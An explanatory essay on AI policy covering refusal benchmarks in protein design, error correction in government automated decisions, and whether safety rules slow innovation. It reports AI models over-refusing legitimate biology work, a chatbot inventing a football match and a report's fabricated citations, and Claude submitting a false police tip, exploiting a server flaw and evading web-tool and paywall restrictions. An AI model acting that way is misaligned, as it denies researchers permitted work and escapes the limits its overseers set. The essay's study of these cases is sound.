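Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks for *RefusalBench*, in three versions each, to measure how often models refuse them. The first version involved an ordinary human protein, the second a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the third a tightly controlled pathogen or a toxin. The team sent all the versions to 19 models in May 2026. The table gives the share of requests that each of seven models refused, and the gap in percentage points between the first and third versions.

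| Model | Ordinary protein | Dangerous microbe | Controlled pathogen or toxin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1 |

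Kimi K2.6 refused the most but hardly distinguished between safe and risky requests, so a high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. Opus 4.7 refused 23 tasks that its predecessor had accepted, and 21 of them involved ordinary human proteins. These added refusals seem to have blocked legitimate work without improving safety, since the predecessor already refused everything in the riskiest group.

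Refusing the riskiest group of requests isn't always right either. Weidener and colleagues framed these requests as legitimate research, and a molecule that binds to a toxin might be an antidote. When they separately tested clearly harmful requests, seven models refused all of them, but three others, including Mistral Large 3, refused only about 1%.

*Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, compared how often AI models refused 61 routine research tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of models and supporting software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. The safety filters seemed to react to alarming vocabulary, which is common in ordinary research on infectious disease.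 GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of routine tasks before they reached the model, which refused only another 4%. Models sometimes identified hazards they had otherwise missed when asked to judge a task's risk instead of doing it, though few tasks got past the filters to test this.

Individual researchers describe the same problem. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biomedical researcher complains that OpenAI's models block ordinary work in genomics and teaching, and objects to being told to apply for special access. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes a similar experience with a question about vaccine design. People whose requests go through rarely post about it, so these complaints can't establish how common the problem is, but they are consistent with the results of the two benchmarks.

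### Strict filters or open tools

Defenders of strict filters accept that most blocked users are innocent, but argue that a pandemic would do far more harm than blocking them does. If a filter lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 10 million people by one in 10,000, it saves an average of 1,000 lives a year, which outweighs a great deal of lost working time. The release of a virus also can't be undone, while a company can loosen a filter that proves too strict, as Anthropic did.

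The same arithmetic can favour open tools. If the filter also delays one treatment each year by five weeks, and that treatment would save 10,000 people a year, nearly 1,000 people die because of the delay. A filter also protects the public only to the extent that attackers lack good alternatives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, and users can run many of them on their own computers. If attackers can switch to tools without safeguards while honest researchers must still use filtered ones, the filters do more harm than good. Open tools also let scientists check one another's work and help students and small laboratories that might struggle to get verified.

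But unguarded models may be less capable than the best guarded ones. If so, filters on the leading models give governments time to close the gaps in DNA screening. This seems a good reason to keep strict filters for the small set of requests that would help most with a weapon, but it doesn't justify blocking work on ordinary human proteins.

*Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, sorts requests in much the same way, into those a model should refuse for everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should always answer. People will disagree about particular requests, but a developer that publishes its results for each category can no longer present blanket refusal as caution, because the results would show its model refusing requests it should answer.

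### Measurements that would decide between them

The most useful experiment would repeat the bench trial with current models and more groups. One group of novices would use only the internet, another the best freely downloadable model, a third a leading model with its filters, and a fourth the same model without them. The tasks would again have to be harmless stand-ins. If novices did no better with the unfiltered leading model than with the downloadable one, the filters would add very little protection. The earlier trial was too small for this. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between success rates of 6% and 12%.

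Developers would also need to know how many dangerous requests their filters miss. Independent experts could write 300 requests with hidden hazards and submit them under supervision. If a filter caught all 300, it would probably miss fewer than 1% of similar requests. The experts would have to write new requests regularly, because attackers change their methods and developers change their filters.

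To show how much safeguards obstruct research, developers should publish the rate of wrongful blocks in each field, based on an independent review of a sample of blocked requests. They could learn more by granting verified access in stages. If 400 laboratories qualified, a company could admit a random half in January and the rest in July, then compare how many experiments each half had finished by June. A large difference would mean that the filters were delaying medicines. If there were no difference, researchers could still reasonably find the filters frustrating, but they would have a weaker case for removing them.

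## Whether errors in government AI can be found and corrected

Someone whose benefit a government agency wrongly stops can't apply to a different government, whereas a biologist whose request is blocked by one company's AI filter can try another company's model. An agency's decisions also have legal force. They can create a debt or end someone's right to stay in the country, often before any court looks at the case.

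Most democracies require agencies to give people reasons for a decision and a way to contest it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer a hearing before they cut off welfare, because a family with no other income can't wait for a correction. Appeals can also help an agency correct faults in its own system, but only if someone there acts on what they reveal. In two well-known failures, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands, agencies took years to do so.

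### Robodebt

In 2016 Australia began using software nationwide to check benefit claimants' reported earnings against tax records. Claimants reported their income every fortnight, but the tax office had annual totals. Unless a claimant supplied old payslips, the software divided the annual total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lose the job, and correctly report no income for the other 13 fortnights. The software spreads the A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates that the agency overpaid this person by A$450 in each of those 13 fortnights. The person is billed A$5,850 but owes nothing.

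Officials had used averaging before, but staff had checked the cases. Automation raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in favour of individual claimants. The department accepted those rulings without appealing, so no higher court considered the method. The department went on using averaging against everyone else, and gave in only in November 2019, when a claimant named Deanna Amato took the department to the Federal Court.

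Testers who checked whether the software divided by 26 correctly would have found almost nothing wrong. The error was misspecification, as with the clinic's waiting times, and the people who received the letters were best placed to notice it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score childcare benefit claims by how likely they were to contain errors. The model had learned from past claims, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials investigated the highest-scoring claims without knowing why the model had picked them.

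The authorities also interpreted the law harshly. A parent who couldn't document a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit, so a missing receipt might lead to a debt of tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of families in 2017, but the highest administrative court didn't abandon the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

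The model was only part of the cause. Officials had wrongly accused parents of fraud before the model existed, and they withheld documents from parents who appealed.

Neither country used a modern language model. Robodebt relied on division, and the Dutch model was a fairly ordinary risk score. The long delays came mostly from how the agencies behaved: they repeated a mistake across thousands of people, sent letters in which people couldn't see the mistake, and treated each complaint as a separate case. An agency could do all of this with a language model too. The fault might then be harder to find, since anyone with payslips and a calculator could check Robodebt's sums. But a language model that read the payslips might have detected that the person had been out of work for half the year.

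### Language models in public agencies

In 2025 the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a language model to look for contracts it could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and found that the model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. Reporters found these errors by comparing the output with public contract records, which they couldn't have done with confidential benefit claims. The department said staff reviewed the model's suggestions before cancelling anything.

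In Britain, West Midlands Police supported banning fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The force's evidence included trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never taken place. The chief constable told members of Parliament that the force hadn't used AI for this work. In January 2026 he admitted that the fictitious match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, and he retired days later. The police inspectorate found other errors in the evidence, so the ban might have gone ahead without Copilot's mistake. The mistake was traced only after the match, too late for an appeal to let the fans in.

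In another Australian case, the government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review software that helps to penalise jobseekers. The review, published in 2025, cited academic work that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from the judgment in Amato's Robodebt case. A university researcher noticed the errors, and Deloitte repaid part of its fee. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a language model.

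The inspector general of Veterans Affairs examined how the department's hospitals used two AI chat tools that staff could use with patients' health information. In a memo published in January 2026, the inspector general warned that the hospital system had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of such tools. The memo didn't report any harm to patients, but that is weak evidence of safety if nobody is recording errors.

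Outsiders found three of these errors because they had something to compare the output with. A claimant who receives a two-line refusal has much less to check it against than a reporter with a contract database. Officials may be slow to look for errors because of automation bias.

### Claude and the Philadelphia police

An agency can also receive errors from AI it doesn't use. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description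 in the area", but left the name and contact fields blank.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). They said a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip was unacceptable.

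Anthropic disclosed other cases two days later. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it shouldn't have, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

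Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task. That explanation seems to fit the false tip less well. A model with live internet access that was told to invent tasks on random web pages was likely to fill in a real form eventually. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic is also changing how it trains the model.

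Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. It didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means the public has to rely on the company's own assessment of the impact.

The spam filter in Philadelphia prevented any harm, but a false tip with a plausible name and telephone number might have reached a detective. The police could require people to confirm their identity before submitting a tip, but this would deter frightened witnesses. They could instead treat an unverified tip only as a reason to look for other evidence.

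### What notice, reasons and appeals can correct

A low error rate can still affect many people. An agency that makes 10 million decisions a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong makes 50,000 wrong decisions. If each one stops a benefit of $300 a month and nobody corrects it, the people affected lose $180 million over a year.

The table shows how this total changes if 90% of justified appeals succeed and the agency repays everything it owes to those who win. In the last row, the agency also studies the successful appeals, finds that one fault caused 60% of all the errors, and reopens every case with that fault. The appeal rates are invented for illustration.

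| What the agency does | Errors corrected | Errors remaining | Benefits lost over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the payment without notice, and nobody appeals | 0 | 50,000 | $180 million |
| Sends a notice without reasons, and 10% of the people wronged appeal | 4,500 | 45,500 | $164 million |
| Gives specific reasons, and 40% appeal | 18,000 | 32,000 | $115 million |
| Does the same, and reopens similar cases | 37,200 | 12,800 | $46 million |

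Reasons are useful only if people can check them. "Your income is too high" gives a claimant little to dispute, whereas "we counted wages from Hill's Bakery for March to June" lets someone who left the bakery in February see the mistake. A language model can explain a wrong decision as fluently as a right one, so the agency should list the facts and the rule it relied on, not just print the model's explanation.

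The largest gain in the table comes from reopening similar cases, which Australia failed to do after losing at the tribunal. An agency can do this only if it has kept a record of how it reached each decision. In August 2026 the National Archives advised that agencies' use of AI doesn't automatically create federal records, and that no single approach to keeping them fits every case (Graham, 2026, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*). If an agency discards the model's input and output, an appeal officer can still decide one case afresh, but the agency would struggle to find everyone else with the same problem.

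Delay is also harmful. If appeals take six months, the 18,000 people who win them go without a total of $32 million in the meantime, and back pay won't restore a home that someone lost while waiting. The agency could keep paying people until it decides their appeals, but some of them wouldn't be entitled to the money, and the agency might not get it all back.

Even a good appeals process misses errors in the cases of people who never appeal. To find those errors, the agency could have staff reinvestigate a random sample of decisions. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 errors, enough to estimate that the rate is between 0.3% and 0.8%. The staff would need to gather their own evidence, because a reviewer who saw only Robodebt's averaged income would have approved the debts.

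### The American rules

The White House budget office (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in a memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo replaced one from the Biden administration but kept many of its safeguards. Friedler and Selbst trace both memos to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2026).

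A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as someone's rights, safety or access to services. This can be so even if a person makes the final decision. For such uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- test the system before using it, by querying it from outside if they can't see the code or data
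- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't work on the system reviews and a named official signs
- monitor the system for poor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate"
- let users and the public give feedback

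An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't follow the required practices. But its chief AI officer can waive a practice by finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer has to recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. The memo exempts small, short pilots that meet certain conditions. It also doesn't cover AI in national security systems, which includes much military AI.

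The memo excludes software that follows only rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a program like Robodebt's, which divided annual income by 26. The Dutch risk score would count as AI, but an agency might argue that the score wasn't a principal basis for stopping a benefit because it was used only to decide whom to investigate.

The memo also doesn't generally require agencies to tell people that AI helped make a decision about them, although the Biden memo had required agencies to notify people whom AI affected negatively. Other laws still entitle many claimants to notice of the decision itself, but someone who doesn't know that software was involved is less likely to suspect that thousands of others have the same problem. The memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant would have to sue under another law.

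In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. But anyone searching agencies' inventories may need to use both terms.

### How agencies met the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that some agencies said they had complied, while others still had requirements to complete. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies and heard back from only some. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses in operation, and had withdrawn four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Energy Department reported a waiver that excused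 a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, though it didn't class the tool as high-impact.

Some agencies reclassified tools instead. The Energy Department changed two Copilot products from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the minimum practices. The change may be correct, since most people use a chatbot to draft emails and summarise documents, but an official could also use one to summarise a claimant's file without anyone updating the inventory. FedScoop reported that the federal personnel agency also considers AI used for quality checks before a job offer to be probably not high-impact.

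The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that hadn't posted updated inventories when FedScoop checked. Homeland Security was working under a partial government shutdown at the time. The department uses an app called Mobile Fortify that lets officers photograph someone and search a database for a match. An appeal is a poor remedy for a wrong match, because officers may already have detained the person.

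### Canada's alternative

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which federal departments have had to follow since 2020, covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including software that follows fixed rules, which may not count as AI. Departments answer a questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four levels by its likely impact, and they must publish the result.

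| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Would it cover a scheme like Robodebt? | Probably not | Yes |
| Must the agency disclose the use of automation to those affected? | No general duty | Yes, above the lowest level |
| Must it explain the decision? | Not under the memo, though other law may require it | Yes, in more detail at higher levels |
| Can people challenge the decision? | Yes, "when appropriate" | Yes, and the department must explain how |
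| Who makes the final decision? | Depends on the use | A person, at the two highest levels |

The Canadian rules fit the lessons of Robodebt better, but departments largely assess themselves, and by 2025 they had published only a few dozen assessments. Many government uses of AI don't involve decisions about individuals, so the low number doesn't prove that departments are ignoring the rules, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence about whether the rules work.

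### The case for adopting AI faster

OMB tells agencies to remove unnecessary restrictions so that they can improve services and save public money. The strongest reason to adopt AI quickly is that existing decisions are often slow, inconsistent or wrong. In 2024, Americans claiming disability benefits waited more than seven months on average for a first decision, and the head of the Social Security Administration estimated that about 30,000 people had died in one year while waiting. In a 2007 study of asylum cases, one Miami judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 88%.

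If staff make 10 million decisions a year and get 2% wrong, replacing them with software that gets 0.5% wrong would prevent 150,000 errors a year. Software also makes some errors easier to correct. An agency that finds a fault in its software can rerun every affected case, but it can't work out which asylum seekers rejected by one human judge would have won before another.

This argument is persuasive where an agency knows how often the AI is wrong and how often staff were wrong before, and keeps the records it needs to rerun cases. Australia's government also expected Robodebt to be efficient, but it produced many false debts. American inventories list the tasks agencies use AI for, but usually don't include either error rate.

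Agencies can measure both overpayments and underpayments of benefits. In SNAP, the American food assistance programme, states investigate a random sample of cases each month, and federal reviewers recheck some of them. In 2024 the two kinds of error together came to 10.9% of the programme's spending. That rate is embarrassing, but it gives anyone proposing new software a baseline to improve on.

For each high-impact use, an agency could publish the number of decisions, the error rate in an independently checked sample, how long people waited, and how many appealed and won. It should separate wrongful refusals from wrongful payments and compare groups such as migrants and people with irregular work, because a low average error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. Appeal figures alone would be misleading, since successful appeals might fall because people had given up.

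A fair test would introduce the software in half of an agency's offices, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later. To distinguish a 2% error rate from 0.5%, reviewers would need to check roughly 900 decisions from each group, and more to allow for differences between offices. If the offices with AI took one month instead of seven to decide a case and made no more errors than the other offices, the agency would have good reason to extend the software to the rest before the year was over.

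## Whether safety requirements slow innovation

Nearly every safety requirement makes people wait for useful products while the makers collect evidence. If a benefits agency first tries new software in half its offices, for example, claimants at the other offices wait another year for quicker decisions. People disagree about how much harm these delays do, what they achieve, and how much of the harm better rules could prevent.

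### Four costs and two benefits

Complaints about regulation tend to lump together four different problems. Delay hurts the people who would have benefited from a product sooner. Producing evidence costs money, mainly for trials and staff. Uncertainty about what a regulator will require makes it hard for a company to plan or raise funds. Some products are never developed because nobody thinks they are worth attempting.

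Delays, expensive trials and uncertainty need different remedies. A regulator can shorten delays by hiring more reviewers, but that doesn't make trials cheaper. Publishing the thresholds for approval reduces uncertainty, but applicants still wait as long for a decision.

Uncertainty about what evidence a regulator will require can also stop a product that would otherwise have been profitable. Suppose a start-up expects a heart monitor to earn $40 million before the cost of approval. If the evidence costs $24 million, the company can expect a profit of $16 million. But if there is an even chance that the regulator will then demand a second study, too expensive to be worth doing, the company is as likely to lose $24 million as to make $16 million. That is an expected loss of $4 million, so it never starts the project. The regulator receives no application, so the abandoned product goes unnoticed.

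Safety requirements prevent some injuries, though these are hard to see because nobody can identify the patients who would otherwise have been hurt. They can also help good products sell. A hospital that can't judge software itself may buy it because a regulator has examined it.

### Evidence from medical devices

The best measurements come from ordinary medical devices. The FDA has sometimes moved one type of device into a lower risk class but not similar types, so economists can compare the two groups. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) linked these changes to patents, FDA records and insurance claims.

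| | From Class III to Class II | From Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Soft contact lenses | Ventilator tubing |
| Innovation | Patents and FDA submissions up 140% to 315% | Modest rise in patents |
| Firms new to the market | Up 600% | Up 72% |
| Serious injuries and malfunctions | No clear change | Fell |

Outpatient procedures that used devices newly moved to Class I also became 32% cheaper. The largest gains in innovation came from small firms with little experience with the FDA.

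Surprisingly, injuries fell when review ended. Rogers thinks this was largely because of the courts. Makers of Class II devices could often defend against lawsuits by citing their FDA clearance. Without that defence, injuring a patient became more expensive, so they took more care. The improvement was greatest among large firms, which fits this explanation, because a small firm can escape a large judgment by going bankrupt.

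These results support lighter rules for established devices much more than for new kinds of AI. Rogers studied devices whose failure modes were mostly well known, and his results suggest that relaxing the rules before a device's failure modes are well known can raise risk. Software that flags bleeding on brain scans may soon count as established, but a chatbot built on a model that changes every few months does not. Lawsuits also protect patients only if someone is clearly liable, and liability for much medical and financial AI is unsettled.

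Research by the economist Ariel Stern suggests that regulatory uncertainty is a large part of the problem. She found that the first company to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA waited about seven months longer than those that followed. She roughly estimates that such a delay costs upward of 7% of the product's expected lifetime revenue, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. The share of firms short of money was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. The technology's novelty had little to do with the delay, and approvals became faster once the FDA published clear guidelines, so clear requirements can speed up innovation.

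Comparisons between countries show that stricter evidence requirements delay products and limit choice, but give doctors better information. In a study described by the London School of Economics (LSE), European doctors could choose from 39 types of stent, the small tubes that hold arteries open, while American doctors had 11. Stents that did reach the United States arrived almost a year later than in Europe. American doctors missed less than the count suggests, because the stents that never reached them made up 81% of Europe's products but only 23% of those implanted there. European doctors also knew less about how well each stent worked, since their regulators often accepted laboratory tests or a small trial without a control group.

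Medical AI devices have multiplied under the existing American rules. Stanford's AI Index counted six FDA authorisations in 2015 and 223 in 2023, and the FDA's list has since grown by more than 300 devices a year. Regulation hasn't stopped medical AI, but these figures can't show how many devices lighter rules would have produced. Hardly any of the devices use generative AI, which could be because the rules favour familiar products or because generative products aren't yet good enough.

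Estimates of what companies spend are weaker evidence. Rogers cites a 2010 survey in which 204 firms put the average cost of bringing a device through the FDA at $24 million for Class II and $75 million for Class III. Most of the firms were young companies reporting their own costs.

The evidence on whether AI rules slow innovation in finance seems to consist only of surveys and lobbying claims. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, firms named data protection as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. The largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of the models, which firms would still have to deal with if there were no rules.

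The closest measurement for software comes from privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that European data protection law drove about a third of apps from Google's store after 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half. This is good evidence that rules can stop developers from attempting new products. But the researchers didn't put a value on the privacy people gained, and findings about phone apps may not apply to systems that approve mortgages.

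### Releasing now, waiting or starting small

Suppose an AI system for hospitals could save ten lives a month, but there is a 5% chance that it has a hidden defect that would kill 2,000 people if everyone got the system. One option is to give it to everyone now. Another is to test it for six more months, which would reveal any such defect and let the maker fix it. A third is to give the system to 5% of patients for two months and then, if nothing goes wrong, to everyone.

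| Choice | Lives saved in six months | Average lives lost to the defect | Compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait six months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release to everyone now | 60 | 100 | 40 worse |
| Start with 5% of patients | 39 | 5 | 34 better |

The trial saves one life in its first two months. After that, a 95% chance of four months' full use adds an average of 38 lives saved. There is a 5% chance that the defect exists. If it does, the trial exposes a twentieth of the patients to it and about 100 of them die, so the trial causes an average of five deaths.

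Whether releasing now is better than waiting depends on how likely the defect is. At 3% the two are equal, because 3% of 2,000 is 60. At 1%, releasing now is expected to save 40 more lives than waiting, and the trial does no better. Developers and their critics often disagree by more than two percentage points about the chance of a serious defect, so they can accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about whether to wait.

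The trial's advantage depends mainly on the assumption that two months with 5% of patients will reveal the defect. If the trial always missed it, the maker would release a defective system in the third month, and the result would be 59 lives worse than waiting. The trial beats waiting only if its chance of catching the defect is above about 63%.

The chance of detecting a defect depends on what the defect does. A hundred deaths from an unusual overdose would be hard to miss, but a hundred extra deaths from heart disease, in a group where 10,000 would have died of it anyway, could easily look like random variation. A two-month trial would also miss a defect that harms people only after a year, or only during a market crash.

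The example also assumes that a death caused by the system counts the same as a death caused by waiting, and that the maker can withdraw the system at once. It leaves out who bears the risk. If the defect exists, the 100 people who die are trial participants, so patients should know that they are in a trial and be able to refuse.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has put staged release into practice. Its AI office can set aside a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office has used this power to let AI systems prescribe.

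Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The software then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Legion Health has a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and Nolla Health's software issues new prescriptions for acne.

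| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every prescription first | 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
| A doctor reviews a sample | 5% to 10% each month | Monthly | Weekly |

Doctronic originally needed 250 cases in total to leave the first stage. The state changed this to 250 for each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The change is sensible, since a good record with blood pressure pills is little evidence of how Doctronic will perform with antidepressants.

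Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026, seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the renewals. Doctors thought the software was overly cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent check.

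According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with Doctronic's software as often as they agreed with each other, which is encouraging for Doctronic. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's software to match its doctors on more than 98% of 250 requests in the first stage and more than 99% of 1,000 in the second, so the doctors can disagree with it at most four times and then nine times. If doctors reviewing antidepressants differ from one another as often as Doctronic's reviewers seem to, even faultless software would fail this requirement, unless the doctors approved nearly everything without much thought. Planting known errors among the cases would be a better test of both the software and its reviewers.

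The stages are also too small to reveal rare dangers. If the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, the first 250 cases have a 22% chance of including one, and 1,250 cases have a 71% chance. Nolla's pilot needs less evidence because its software can choose only from approved creams and gels, and a bad choice will usually do no more than irritate the skin. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, clinicians had agreed with more than 96% of the recommendations from Nolla's software before the pilot.

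In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, complaining that nobody had consulted the board and that patients might stay on outdated drugs for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The board and the AI office have since formed a working group. The American College of Physicians objects to the pilot's later stages, because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Stable patients lose little when software handles their refills, provided it can recognise which patients are stable.

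The pilots also depend on federal regulators choosing not to intervene. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the law professor Sara Gerke has asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needed FDA review. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A company that relies on such a signal could lose its business if officials change their minds.

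About three months into Doctronic's pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, although outside testers found ways to attack the system. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Utah can't tell what patients would lose from a slower rollout until it knows how many people took their medicine because of the service. It could find out by offering early access to a random half of applicants and comparing how many in each half ran out of pills.

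### Test environments, shared tests and audits

Since 2016, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has run a sandbox in which firms test new products on a limited number of real customers while the authority watches. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than firms that hadn't entered. Investors presumably valued the closer contact with the regulator because it reduces uncertainty. The study measured funding, so it can't show whether customers were safer.

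In 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority added AI Live Testing, a scheme in which it works with firms, including NatWest and Monzo, as they put AI into use. Such a scheme can settle what one bank must prove about its own system, but the regulator would have to test 20 banks' systems together to find out whether they might all sell at once.

Firms can also share the cost of safety testing. If 20 banks each spend £500,000 testing the same foundation model for the same faults, they spend £10 million. One shared test, plus £50,000 at each bank to try the model on its own customers, would cost £1.5 million. Small banks would gain most, since the full test takes a larger part of their budget. But a fault missed by the shared test would reach all 20 banks, so they should occasionally pay a different team to repeat the test.

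Some evidence is getting cheaper anyway, thanks to machine-checked proofs and the change plans that device companies agree with the FDA.

An independent audit does not have to delay a release, because auditors can work while a product is in development or already in use. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 takes this approach. In December Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The auditors may have to start before they know which standards to apply. The companies will also choose their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Publishing the findings would help outsiders notice any leniency.

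### Pressure to move faster

The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk AI. The rules for uses such as credit scoring and hiring were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Each member country should have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2027.

Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). A company that follows an official standard can presume it has met the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Without the postponement, companies would have had to comply with requirements that the standards had not yet spelled out.

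Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks welcomed the extra time. Since August, however, they have had to tell customers when they are using a chatbot. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU delayed excessive demands without removing them. The postponement also makes loan applicants wait 16 months longer for the protections, and it doesn't help a bank that is designing a credit model now and still lacks most of the standards.

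The Pentagon has gone much further. In his January 2026 memo on AI, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and he wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Testers running 1,000 trials a day for 30 days could show only that a model fails less than about once in 10,000 cases. That might be enough for summarising reports, but it is far too little for choosing targets. Hegseth is right that a slow army can lose lives too, but he did not estimate how many would be lost to a delay, so nobody can weigh them against the harm from a wrong strike.

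### Lives lost to delay

Regulators have a reason to be too cautious. Families testify before Congress if the FDA approves a device that kills 100 people, but if it delays a device that would have saved 1,000, most of their families never learn that the device existed. An agency that wants to avoid blame will therefore demand more evidence than patients would choose for themselves.

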